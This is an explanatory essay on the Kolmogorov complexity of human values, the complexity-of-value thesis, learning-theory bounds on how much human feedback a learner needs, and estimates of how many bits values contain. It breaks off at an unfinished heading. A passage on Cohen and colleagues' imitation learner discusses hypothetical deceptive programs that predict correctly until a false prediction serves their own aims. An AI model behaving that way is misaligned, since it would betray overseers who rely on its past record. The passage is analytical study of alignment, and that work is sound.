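# The Kolmogorov complexity of human values and the feedback needed to specify them

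## What does it mean to measure human values in bits?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. It measures the information in a single object, whereas earlier information theory had measured the average information in a source of messages. In the 2000s, writers concerned with the safety of advanced AI began to apply it to human values. Here the object is a rule that scores or ranks outcomes as people would, called the value function, or V. V has some minimum length, and a machine that is to act on V must get that many bits from its designers, from people's feedback, or from knowledge it already has. Writers disagree about how long V is and how much its length matters.

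### Shortest programs

Fix a universal computer, that is, one that can run any program. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on this computer and then stops. Take two strings of 32 digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

11010001101110100101100011100101

A program for the first string can amount to "print 01 sixteen times". The second looks like a run of coin tosses, and probably has no shorter program than "print" followed by the string itself. At this length the instructions take up more room than the digits, so the contrast is clearer if both strings are a million digits long. The regular string then needs a short loop and the number 500,000, which fits in 19 bits, while the random one still needs about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

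However, something that looks random can still have low complexity. The first million binary digits of pi resemble coin tosses, but a short program computes them. K measures the length of the shortest description that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. It also has little to do with depth or subtlety. K is highest for completely random things, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in his notes on *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015). A value function that scored every outcome by coin toss would have a far higher K than any human morality.

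No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Shalizi's notes give a short proof. Suppose a program P could do this. One could then write a program W that goes through all strings in order of length, applies P to each, and outputs the first string whose complexity is greater than W's own length. But W has just produced that string, so its complexity is at most W's length, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds are still possible, since the length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x). Lower bounds are much harder, because for any sound set of axioms there is a threshold above which no proof can establish the complexity of a particular string, even though almost all long strings lie above it. Any figure for the complexity of human values is therefore an upper bound or a guess. It also depends on the chosen computer, but only up to an additive constant that is the same for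 every x, because each universal computer can emulate any other.

A learner often starts with some data, and conditional complexity covers this case. K(x|D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given the data D as input. Suppose D is a library of a million texts and x is one of them. Specifying x on its own might take millions of bits, but a program that has the library needs only the shelf number, about 20 bits, and an instruction to fetch the text. A description like this, which identifies an object by referring to something that already contains it, is a pointer. The pointer does not make x any simpler. Up to small terms, K(x) is at most K(D) plus K(x|D), so the bits missing from the pointer are ones that someone had to put in the library.

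Description length also gives a way to assign probabilities. Solomonoff's universal prior is a probability distribution over all computable hypotheses that gives a hypothesis of description length K a weight of about 2^−K. A 10-bit hypothesis gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit hypothesis gets 1/1,048,576, so before any evidence comes in, the shorter one is 1,024 times as probable. Suppose the 20-bit hypothesis predicts each of a series of yes/no observations with certainty, while the 10-bit hypothesis gives each one even odds. Every observation halves the shorter hypothesis's advantage, and after ten of them the two are equally probable. It therefore takes ten bits of evidence to offset ten extra bits of length, and the general form of this relationship limits the errors of an ideal learner.

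### Programs that nobody could run

K measures the length of a program and ignores its running time. For example, a program of about a page could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish the search. Programs that play well in practice are much longer because they store knowledge about positions to replace computation that would take too long.

The same could hold for V. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes an extreme case. A Turing machine with only 100 states might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turned out much like humanity. K(V) would then be tiny, but the computation is far beyond any real machine and would create and destroy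 a vast number of minds. Arbital's definition therefore restricts the thesis to viable and acceptable methods of building AI.

For a learner with limited computing time, the relevant quantity is therefore the length of the shortest program that runs in reasonable time, which can exceed K(V) by any amount. Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory, proposed a compromise that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. By that measure, a 100-bit program that needs 2^200 steps counts as 300 bits. Even this penalty for running time is mild, because 300 bits is fewer than 40 characters of plain text, yet nobody could run the program.

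### What is V?

Measuring K(V) requires saying what V is, and people use the term loosely. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala wrote that no satisfactory definition of human values existed, and proposed that they are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, in the reinforcement learning sense. Most discussions of complexity treat V more abstractly, and move between a ranking of world states, a predictor of people's judgements, and a procedure that would settle those judgements.

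If a state of the world consisted of ten yes/no features, such as whether the family dog survived, there would be 1,024 possible states, and an arbitrary ranking of them from best to worst would take about 8,770 bits to write down. A ranking that comes from adding up ten 8-bit weights, one for each feature, would take only 80 bits. With twenty features, the figures are about 19.5 million bits and 160 bits. So we can infer almost nothing about the length of V from the number of possible situations. The length depends on how many exceptions and interactions the ranking contains that no short formula captures, and on how long the definitions of the features are. A program that starts from a physical description of the world must be able to recognise a surviving dog in it, and the code for doing so may be far longer than the weight for that feature.

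A program that predicts people's judgements differs from the ranking because it must reproduce their mistakes, their moods and the effect of a question's wording, along with what they care about. For people as they are, it is probably longer than the ranking, but it can also be much shorter. One line is enough to predict a survey respondent who always ticks the first box, without any information about what she wants.

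The procedure looks shortest of all. "Find out what people would agree on if they knew more and had thought for longer" is one English sentence, and it roughly describes coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at. The sentence is short only because it refers to people, so its length is a conditional complexity, with humanity as the data D. The procedure outputs some V from that data, and K(V) can be anything up to the length of the procedure plus the information in the people it consults. The Arbital page classes such proposals as "meta" solutions, along with an AI that asks about ambiguous cases and one that models what its user means. It instead defines the complexity of value for an AI that must be complete when its designers finish it and can take in no further data from humans. The objection that the AI could just ask therefore doesn't contradict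 the thesis. Whether anyone can write the asking procedure is a separate question, and the page lists finding simple rules that turn observations of people into their true values as an unsolved problem.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

The thesis goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The device does not accept English, so he tells it to favour outcomes that put her farther from the building's centre. It gets her out in ways a human rescuer would not have thought of. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, or, if he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey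 window and breaks her neck.

Each patch to the wish leads to another, and the wish grows towards a giant lookup table with an entry for every possible course of events. The owner wanted his mother alive, but he also cares whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, whether the dog dies, and whose life it would be acceptable to trade for hers. Yudkowsky grants that a person's brain is finite, so some finite program describes all the judgements that person would make, but he adds that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small." A safe genie is one that already shares the wisher's criteria, so the wisher can tell it "do what I should wish for". That wish is a pointer in the sense used in the previous sections, and it works only because the genie already contains the criteria it points to.

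Two 2011 papers put the argument before AI researchers. The longer one states the claim in its title, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures". In the conference version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that people often respond to the problem of making a superintelligent system turn out well by proposing a simple design that supposedly suffices. He answered that the problem is solvable, but not simply, and recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which cites the 2011 work, gives the plainest wording of the claim. Its Complexity of Value Thesis is that "human values are complex in the sense of having high algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity." He extended the thesis to idealised values, meaning what people would want with unlimited knowledge and time to reflect.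 He then restated it as a requirement for AI: to bring about valuable outcomes, an AI must have complex information in its utility function, so an instruction such as "just make humans happy" is not enough.

The two statements are not quite equivalent. An exact copy of V could take a great many bits even if a much shorter rule produced outcomes that people would gladly accept. The length of human values therefore implies a requirement on machines only if every adequate substitute is also long. Arbital's later formulation includes this premise, because its test is whether any simple specification achieves "enough of the possible value".

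The case for high complexity rests on examples and a presumption. Arbital's main example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A hedonist will reply that these are all means to happiness, but a powerful optimiser of happiness alone would probably set a large number of brains to maximum happiness, with no freedom or friendship. A determined hedonist can accept that outcome, but most people would not, and the thesis is about their values. It is also not obvious that happiness has a short definition. In another of Arbital's illustrations, a designer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI suggests tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world,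 and each time the designer has to supply a fact that their earlier answers did not imply.

Counting gives weaker support than it seems to for the presumption that clever reductions of value to a single principle will fail. Most 1,000-byte strings have no much shorter description, but that result applies to strings drawn at random, and evolution, upbringing and culture did not draw human values at random. Human values are the output of processes that may have a fairly short description, just as the digits of pi are the output of a short program. The failure of past reductions, from Jeremy Bentham's pleasure onwards, seems better evidence, although failing to find a short program for a string cannot show that none exists. The thesis is best read as a well-motivated conjecture whose strength depends on size estimates that the 2007 essay did not attempt.

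### Length, fragility and learning

Discussions of the thesis often conflate it with two other claims. One is that small errors in V are disastrous. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, treats this as a separate thesis, the fragility of value. It compares fragility to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not reach someone 90% like the friend. Fragility does not depend on length. A ten-digit number holds only about 33 bits, and one wrong digit ruins it, while a photograph holds millions of bits, and many can be corrupted before the face becomes hard to recognise. V could resemble either, because how much error it tolerates depends on its structure rather than its length.

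Yudkowsky's texts do not make the other claim, that machines will not learn human values. In 2013 he thought it possible, "in principle and in difficult practice", to convey the information in human preferences to an AI. In May 2024 he added a note to the 2007 essay objecting to readers who took it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand what people value. He wrote that the essay concerns how much information has to go into an AI's goals, and was never about what an AI could predict. Length alone would be a poor reason for pessimism, since the grammar and vocabulary of English take many bits too, and machines have learned them.

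An earlier dispute involved the same distinction. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in *Magical Categories* (2008), objecting that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in his *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones. He was right about recognition, but a network learns that difference from examples of both that someone gives it, and Yudkowsky was worried about the cases that nobody thinks to include in the examples.

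Arbital states the worry more carefully. Suppose V takes 1,000 bytes to specify, and 50 of those bytes encode distinctions that don't affect the label of any example. The learner could then fit every example and still fill in those 50 bytes in any way. No number of additional examples of the same kind would help.

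## How does the length of a description limit a learner's mistakes?

A person compares pairs of a machine's outputs and says which in each pair is better, and a learner predicts each answer before it arrives. If the learner starts from the universal prior, the total number of bad predictions it can make is at most proportional to K, the length of the shortest program that computes the person's answers from the questions. K equals the length of V only if the answers express V faithfully. The argument limits how much weight the true program can lose, and it is simplest when the person never errs.

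### Answers without errors

Suppose the person answers every question by one fixed rule. A weighted-majority learner keeps a list of candidate rules and gives a rule of length L the weight 2^−L. For each question, it predicts the answer whose candidates have more total weight. When the person replies, it deletes every candidate that got the answer wrong.

Whenever the forecast is wrong, the learner deletes candidates that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, so after M mistakes it is at most 2^−M. The true rule never gets an answer wrong, so its weight of 2^−K always remains in the total. Hence 2^−K is at most 2^−M, and M is at most K. A learner facing a 20-bit rule will make at most 20 mistakes, whether the person answers a hundred questions or a billion.

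The same result follows from the log-loss, which also works for unreliable answers. The log-loss of a forecast is −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability the learner gave to the answer that occurred. It is zero if the learner was certain of that answer, one bit if it gave even odds and 3.3 bits if it gave a 10% chance. The learner makes a mistake only when it gave the true answer a probability of one half or less, so each mistake adds at least one bit to the total. The proof in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses this step. The log-losses add up to −log2 of the probability the learner gave to the whole series of answers. That probability is at least 2^−K, the weight of the true rule, so the total is at most K bits.

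### Answers with errors

People contradict themselves, so a realistic rule gives probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the person prefers the first output. After each answer, the learner applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the answer. If it instead deleted every candidate that had favoured the other answer, it would soon delete the true rule. Let μ be the true probabilities, whose shortest program is K bits long, and let ξ be the learner's weighted average of all its candidates.

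For any series of answers x, ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is the true rule's weight times μ(x). Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K μ(x)

and, taking logarithms,

log2 μ(x) − log2 ξ(x) ≤ K.

The left-hand side is the learner's total log-loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who knows μ. This excess is at most K bits, however long the series is. It is the sum of the excesses on the individual questions, because the probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

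The last step is Pinsker's inequality, which turns log-loss into squared error. If y is the true probability of an answer and z is the learner's forecast, then

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

The right-hand side is the expected excess log-loss on that question, measured with natural logarithms, so that one bit counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. With a true probability of 0.8 and a forecast of 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.18 and the right-hand side is 0.193. Adding up over all questions and dividing by two gives Solomonoff's bound:

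expected sum of (y − z)² over all time ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.35 K.

Solomonoff published this result in 1978. Marcus Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* and *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* both give the bound as ½ ln 2 · K(μ) for every computable μ, omitting an additive constant that depends on the choice of universal computer. A forecast that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum, so the learner is expected to be off by that much or more on at most about 35 · K(μ) questions.

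The total error is unlikely to be far above K ln 2, the ceiling on its expected value. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) points this out using a closely related measure of error. The chance that the total exceeds K ln 2 by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is about one in 22,000 for c = 20.

The universal prior is not computable, so nobody can run this learner. However, Hutter gives the bound for any countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, log2(1/w) replaces K. Conditional complexity enters the bound because earlier data can raise that weight. If they had raised it to one in a thousand, the learner could lose only about ten more bits, however long the program was.

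Squared error is not quite the same as mistakes. If the person's answers are partly random, even the ideal forecaster gets some wrong, and the learner can only hope to approach that rate. Hutter works out how long a learner takes to turn a profit in a dice game. One die has four black faces and two white ones, the other has the colours reversed, and a dealer picks between them by a hidden rule. A player stakes $3 a round and gets $5 back for a correct guess, so must be right more than 60% of the time to make money. Someone who knew the dealer's rule would be right two times in three. By Hutter's bound, the learner is in profit after about 330 × ln 2 × K rounds, or 229K. That is some 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit rule and 2.3 billion for a rule of ten million bits. Hutter adds that the learner might turn a profit sooner, since this is only an upper bound. The constant is large because the noise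 hides most of the signal, and a person whose comparisons match their own considered view two times in three would be about as hard to learn from as the dice.

### About K answers are also necessary

A better learner could get by with far fewer than K bits for some rules of length K, but not for most. Suppose the person's answers are a list of K coin tosses, fixed in advance, and question i asks for toss i. A program for the list needs about K bits. Earlier answers carry no information about later ones, so every learner makes K/2 mistakes on average. A learner that forecasts 50% each time has a squared error of 1/4 per question, and its total of K/4 is not far below Solomonoff's ceiling of 0.35K. If an adversary instead waits for each forecast and gives the opposite answer, any learner that does not randomise makes K mistakes on K questions, which is the limit for the weighted-majority learner.

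Letting the learner choose its questions does not help either. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so for some person at least 2^(K−n) of the 2^K possible lists are still consistent with the first n answers, and the learner cannot be sure of that person's whole list until n reaches K. This argument applies to typical K-bit rules. Fewer answers are enough if the learner's prior gives the rule a high probability, or if many of the rule's bits never affect an answer.

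### Randomly drawn examples

The bounds so far hold for questions in any order. A third bound covers the more common situation in machine learning, where examples are drawn independently at random from one source and the learner needs a rule that will do well on further draws. Leslie Valiant set out the general framework for such problems in 1984. Anselm Blumer and colleagues later showed that finding a short rule that fits the data is enough for learning in this sense, a result known as Occam learning.

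Suppose the answers contain no errors and the learner picks any rule of at most K bits that fits all m examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If no program is the beginning of another, as is standard in the theory, there are at most 2^K programs of at most K bits. The chance that even one bad rule among them fits all the examples is therefore at most 2^K e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

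m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra examples. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion at ε = 1% takes about 1,600 more, whatever the size of K. Improving accuracy requires more data, because halving ε doubles the number of examples.

| K in bits | Size as a file | Total squared error, at most | Mistakes with error-free answers, at most | Random examples that suffice for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence |
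|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1.25 kilobytes | 3,466 | 10,000 | 694,000 |
| 10^7 | 1.25 megabytes | 3.5 million | 10 million | 693 million |
| 10^9 | 125 megabytes | 347 million | 1 billion | 69 billion |

Every column grows in proportion to K, so if two estimates of the size of human values differ by a factor of 100, the feedback needed differs by the same factor. The last column is the largest because it counts all examples, whereas the mistake bound counts only those the learner gets wrong.

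### What the totals leave out

A bound on a learner's total mistakes doesn't determine when they happen, so ten million mistakes could all come in the first month or be spread over centuries. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) therefore treats total errors, errors at a single step and future errors separately. Hutter describes the total and future bounds as strong and the single-step bounds as weak. For example, a learner might have to predict, pixel by pixel, a black-and-white picture of a million random dots that is shown again and again. The total bound allows it a million mistakes, but nearly all of them fall in the first showing. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that, in general, the errors still to come depend on the probability the learner assigns to the true continuation, given everything it has seen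 so far.

A learner can also make mistakes very late. The 50 untested bytes in Arbital's example are 400 bits, so a learner could forecast correctly for years and still make up to 400 mistakes once questions begin to depend on those bytes. No one could tell from its record that these mistakes were coming.

The bounds also give little information about how harmful a mistake is. Hutter extends them from forecasts to decisions by assuming that each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible outcome. If an ideal decision-maker who knew μ would lose nothing, the learner's total expected loss is at most 2K ln 2, or about 1.4K. For a K of 10^4, that equals the loss from about 14,000 worst-case outcomes. This may be acceptable for film recommendations spread over millions of users, where the worst case is a dull evening, but if the worst case is a death, the same formula allows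 14,000 deaths. Without a cap on the loss there is no bound, which is a problem when a learned rule can be right nearly everywhere and have one disastrous exception.

All of these guarantees apply only to the questions that someone asks. This is clearest in the Occam bound, where 99% accuracy means being right on 99% of draws from the source that supplied the examples. A rule that is wrong on 1% of ordinary requests may be wrong on every request of some rare kind, and if that kind becomes common after training, the 99% figure no longer holds.

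Finally, the bounds apply to predicting feedback, and inferring values from people's choices is a further problem. If people tend to prefer the more flattering of two answers, that tendency is part of μ, and the theorem guarantees that the learner's forecasts will come to include it.

### When the learner's own actions choose the questions

A learner that only forecasts can tolerate its K mistakes because it always sees the right answer and its mistakes don't affect the next question. But a learner that acts without asking isn't told what the person would have done. Its actions also determine which situations it meets next, so one early error can lead it into circumstances that its training never covered. If it looks for the action with the highest estimated value, it will also be drawn towards situations where its estimates are too high, and these may be the ones where it has had little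 feedback.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied this problem for a learner that copies a person, the demonstrator. Earlier theory had assumed an environment that restarts, such as a driving program that gets a new car after each crash. They wanted a guarantee that holds without restarts. Their imitator keeps a weighted list of models of the demonstrator and uses the ones with the highest weights. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these top models assigns to it. It acts with those probabilities and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if three top models give braking a probability of 90%, 80% and 70% and give steering the rest, the imitator brakes with a probability of 70%, steers with 10% and asks with 20%. As the models come to agree, it asks less often.

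The result is weaker than the mistake bounds. Let w be the weight that the imitator's prior gives to the true demonstrator, let A be the number of possible actions, and let α be a setting that decides how many models count as top models. The theorem limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. The expected sum is at most

A × α^−3 × (24/w + 12).

The cube means that the imitator may keep asking forever, provided it asks less and less often. A second theorem shows that the true demonstrator stays among the top models with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. The bound therefore grows as the fourth power of 1/w, as noted in the paper. Under a universal prior w is 2^−K, so the bound grows exponentially in K, as 2^(4K), and each additional bit multiplies it by 16.

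The theorem shows that a ceiling exists, but the ceiling is too high to be useful even for very simple demonstrators. With a K of 10, two actions and α at a hundredth of w, it is about 5 × 10^19, whereas the weighted-majority learner makes at most ten mistakes on a rule of that length. With a K of 10^4, it has more than 12,000 digits. The guarantee about dangerous events has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. But for the same 10-bit demonstrator over a thousand steps, "sufficiently unlikely" means a probability of less than one in 10 to the power of about a hundred million.

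In practice, the imitator does much better than its bound. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent (a K of 19 bits). Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator queried the agent 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. About 12,000 of the steps called for a recommendation, so it queried on roughly 4% of them. The theorem's bound for this set-up is around 2 × 10^50. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

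Part of it cannot be removed without further assumptions. A comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the paper, describes essentially the following worst case. There are 2^K equally weighted hypotheses, and on each question a different one disagrees with all the rest. A weighted-majority learner makes at most one mistake, because if the lone dissenter is right, all the others are eliminated. If one mistake would be fatal, however, the learner has to ask for the answer whenever there is a dissenter. Each answer normally eliminates only that hypothesis, so the learner may have to ask nearly 2^K times. In general, a learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs about K of them, while one that must never make a mistake may need a number of questions exponential in K.

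Cohen accepted the example but thought it "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. Most wrong hypotheses fail early. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth will have predicted something else. While hypotheses keep failing at this rate, the number of questions grows with K rather than 2^K. The learner needs many more questions once the only rivals left agree with the truth almost always and differ at a few moments. The commenters were mostly concerned with hypotheses that do this by design. A long enough program can contain a simulated agent with its own aims, which forecasts correctly until a false forecast would serve those aims.

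Another commenter sketched an algorithm that separates the two phases. Suppose the dangerous hypotheses have a total weight of at most b, and the truth has a weight of at least t. The learner goes ahead when the weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than b, since the dangerous hypotheses could not have changed which answer has more weight. Otherwise it asks. While the surviving weight is much greater than b, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis, and only about b/t of them are left. The total number of questions is roughly log2(1/b) + b/t. If K is ten million and the dangerous hypotheses together outweigh the truth by a factor of 2^10, the learner needs about ten million questions and then a thousand more. If the factor is 2^100, the second term is about 10^30, which is far too many questions to ask.

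The dispute then came down to the size of that factor. One participant gave significant probability to a factor of 2^100 or more, because a difference of 100 bits would be unsurprising among programs of a trillion bits. Cohen expected the deceptive programs to be longer, since they have to compute the truth and also work out when to depart from it. The reply was that a part of a program need not have a shorter description than the whole. For example, a program that searches for a good model of a person and runs it may be much shorter than the model itself. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the factor, and Cohen's case depends on an informal claim about which programs are short.

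Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success differently. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. A 99.99% chance of safety in each round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. They prove that in general any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the class of possible mentors is learnable in the ordinary sense, they prove that there is an algorithm whose shortfall against the mentor and rate of asking both fall towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

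Ordinary learning theory requires only that the total loss grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss goes to zero. A learner that makes at most K mistakes meets this standard. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that when damage is permanent, the total itself has to shrink towards zero. Its learner acts alone only in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asks in all others. This avoids the endless questioning of the lone-dissenter example only if nearby states call for similar actions. That condition can fail, since two medical cases can be close by almost any measure but call for different actions because only one patient agreed to the operation.

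## How many bits might human values contain?

No one has measured K(V). People have instead estimated the information in a genome, a shelf of books or a lifetime of memories, and each of these limits K(V) only under certain assumptions. The blog post *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) notes that any information in a person's brain was either in the fertilised egg or came in after conception. If V is somewhere in the brain, K(V) is at most the information from both sources plus the length of a program that reads V out of the brain. Some of the estimates are in bytes. A byte is 8 bits, so a megabyte is 8 million bits.

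### The information in a genome

Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A person has two copies, one from each parent, which together take about 12 billion bits. But the copies are nearly identical, and the best compression programs save about 25% on a single copy, so *How Much Information is in DNA?* (Dynomight, 2025) puts the compressed total for both copies at no more than 4.6 billion bits.

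Much of this DNA seems to make no difference to the body. Biologists estimate the share that matters by comparing species. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so important stretches of DNA change more slowly than the rest. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated that selection constrains 8.2% of the genome in this way. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports that a newer comparison of 240 mammal species found at least 11.6% to be constrained, or 332 million of 2.85 billion bases. At 2 bits per base, that is 6.6 × 10^8 bits, or 83 megabytes.

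A large mapping project called ENCODE put the functional share of the genome at 80%, which would be about 5 billion bits. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* attributes the gap to ENCODE's much broader definition, which included any stretch of DNA that showed one of several kinds of biochemical activity, such as being copied into RNA, whether or not a change there would harm the organism. The figure based on selection is more relevant to values, because a base that can change without affecting the person carries no information about what the person wants. It may be somewhat low, since comparisons across mammals can miss DNA that became important only recently in our lineage.

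Dynomight uses a different test, asking how far one could shorten a person's DNA and still get an embryo that would look and behave the same. Dynomight's own guess is that the shortened DNA would need between 2% and 25% of the full 12 billion bits. The essay converts this to 60 to 750 megabytes, but it counts the 2 bits per base twice. The correct range is 30 to 375 megabytes, or 2.4 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 bits.

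### From a genome to values

All of these figures describe the recipe for a person. *Kolmogorov complexity of human values*, a post on LessWrong, argues from such a recipe to V. In its argument, an enormous computer simulates people atom by atom, in large enough numbers to form societies, and studies them until it determines what they value. The inputs are the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, the table that matches DNA triplets to amino acids, and some facts about the Earth's climate and chemistry. The post gives their size as "O(10Gb)", where "b" must mean bits, since the human genome alone takes 6.2 billion of them. The crops could take up more of the input than the people do, since plant genomes range from 10^8 to 10^11 base pairs, according to Bar-Yam's *Human Civilization I*, a textbook chapter on measuring complexity.

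The bound assumes a decoder, since DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. One reader of Dynomight's essay objected on the Asimov Press site that a machine able to build a human cell from a DNA sequence would take a lot of bits to describe. In the LessWrong argument, simulated physics replaces that machine, but the program still needs a description of one egg cell and a womb. Bar-Yam guesses that the rest of the cell might take 10^4 to 10^6 bits, but allows that it could contain a tenth as much information as the genome. He expects chance events during development to add less than a factor of two. With unlimited computation, the decoder is probably a small part of the total.

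The larger assumption is that there would be enough computing power to run the simulation. Like the one-page program that plays perfect chess, it is short to write but impossible to run, and the post's writer doubts that even a newly superintelligent machine could run it. The simulation would also contain people who could suffer, a problem the writer sets aside for the sake of argument.

Even with an unlimited computer, someone would still have to write the program that does the research and outputs V. This is the unsolved problem on Arbital's list, and nobody knows how many bits it would add. The simulated people would also have their own history, with different languages, religions and laws, so the post applies the bound only to values that don't depend on social context. A bound for the values of people alive today would have to include whatever bits history contributed.

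### Counting books

A machine of roughly human ability could not use a genome this way, so the post also estimates how much written material it would need before people could reasonably trust it with a task such as curing cancer. The high estimate is a library on how not to kill, damage or silence people, with a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, ergonomics and sociology. The post puts this at O(100Gb), or perhaps O(1Tb) if the books have many pictures.

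The low estimates are based on how much people need to learn to look after animals or children successfully. Zookeepers keep most animals alive, and even breed them, after reading a modest number of books. Ten long books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine come to O(100Mb), or O(1Gb) with pictures. A handful of good parenting books, about 10Mb, can make a noticeable difference to how well someone raises a child, so one guess is that everything a parent has learned about parenting comes to about ten times as much. The overall range is 10^8 to 10^12 bytes.

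The "b" in these estimates has to mean bytes, since twenty books of 1,000 pages, at 3,000 characters a page and one byte a character, take up 60 megabytes, which rounds to the post's 100. Its range is therefore 8 × 10^8 to 8 × 10^12 bits before compression. Bar-Yam cites experiments in which people guessed the next letter of an English text, which put its information content at about 1 bit per character. At that rate the twenty books hold about 6 × 10^7 bits and the whole library, without pictures, about 3 × 10^10. The post mentions compression but leaves it out as less than a factor of ten, which is about right for the text alone. The rest of the difference at the high end comes from rounding and from pictures, for which the post allows a factor of ten.

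A more serious problem is that the books mostly cover how to look after people and animals, not what people value. A veterinary textbook gives the dose of sedative that will kill a tiger, which a poacher could use as easily as a vet. The vet also wants the tiger to live, but the book doesn't teach this because its writers assume that readers already want it. So the estimate includes a great deal that isn't part of V and may leave out the part that matters most. There is a reason to include such facts, since a machine that means well but knows no medicine could still kill its patients. But a capable machine would learn most of them anyway in learning about the world.

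The books also assume readers who know what the words mean. Bar-Yam raises this problem when he uses text to measure the complexity of animals. The word "frog" relies on what the reader already knows about frogs, so the length of an English description leaves that knowledge out. The post makes a similar assumption, because its estimate is of how much more information a machine needs when it already has a language model and a copy of the internet. The low figures are therefore estimates of a conditional complexity K(V|D), where D is very large.

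People may also be unable to write down some of their values. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), most human values are implicit, meaning that people use them to make decisions without being aware of it. King Midas, for example, didn't think to mention that he still wanted to be able to eat when he wished for the golden touch. If this is right, more books would not necessarily contain more of V, and some of V might appear only in what people do.

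The low estimates assume a low standard. The post's writer accepts that zoo animals don't have very good lives, and asks only for a starting point that people would survive and could improve by complaining. The writer thinks a final model of human values, in any usable form, might be "truly vast". The parenting figure also relies on guesses about how much a few books help and how much parents already know. It leaves out instinct and the other advantages parents have from being human.

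*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) repeats a conjecture that many tasks have no formal specification shorter than a million lines of code. Its examples of tasks that are hard to specify include translating text and recommending content. By Bar-Yam's rule of thumb of several bits per line of a program, a million lines would contain a few million bits. The EU's AI Act is shorter, at 144 pages or about 430,000 bits of text, but it is far from a formal specification. If V has to determine what counts as a good translation or a good recommendation, along with much else, a few million bits is probably a conservative minimum. This is the only figure in this section that suggests a minimum, and it rests on a conjecture.

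### What a person can store

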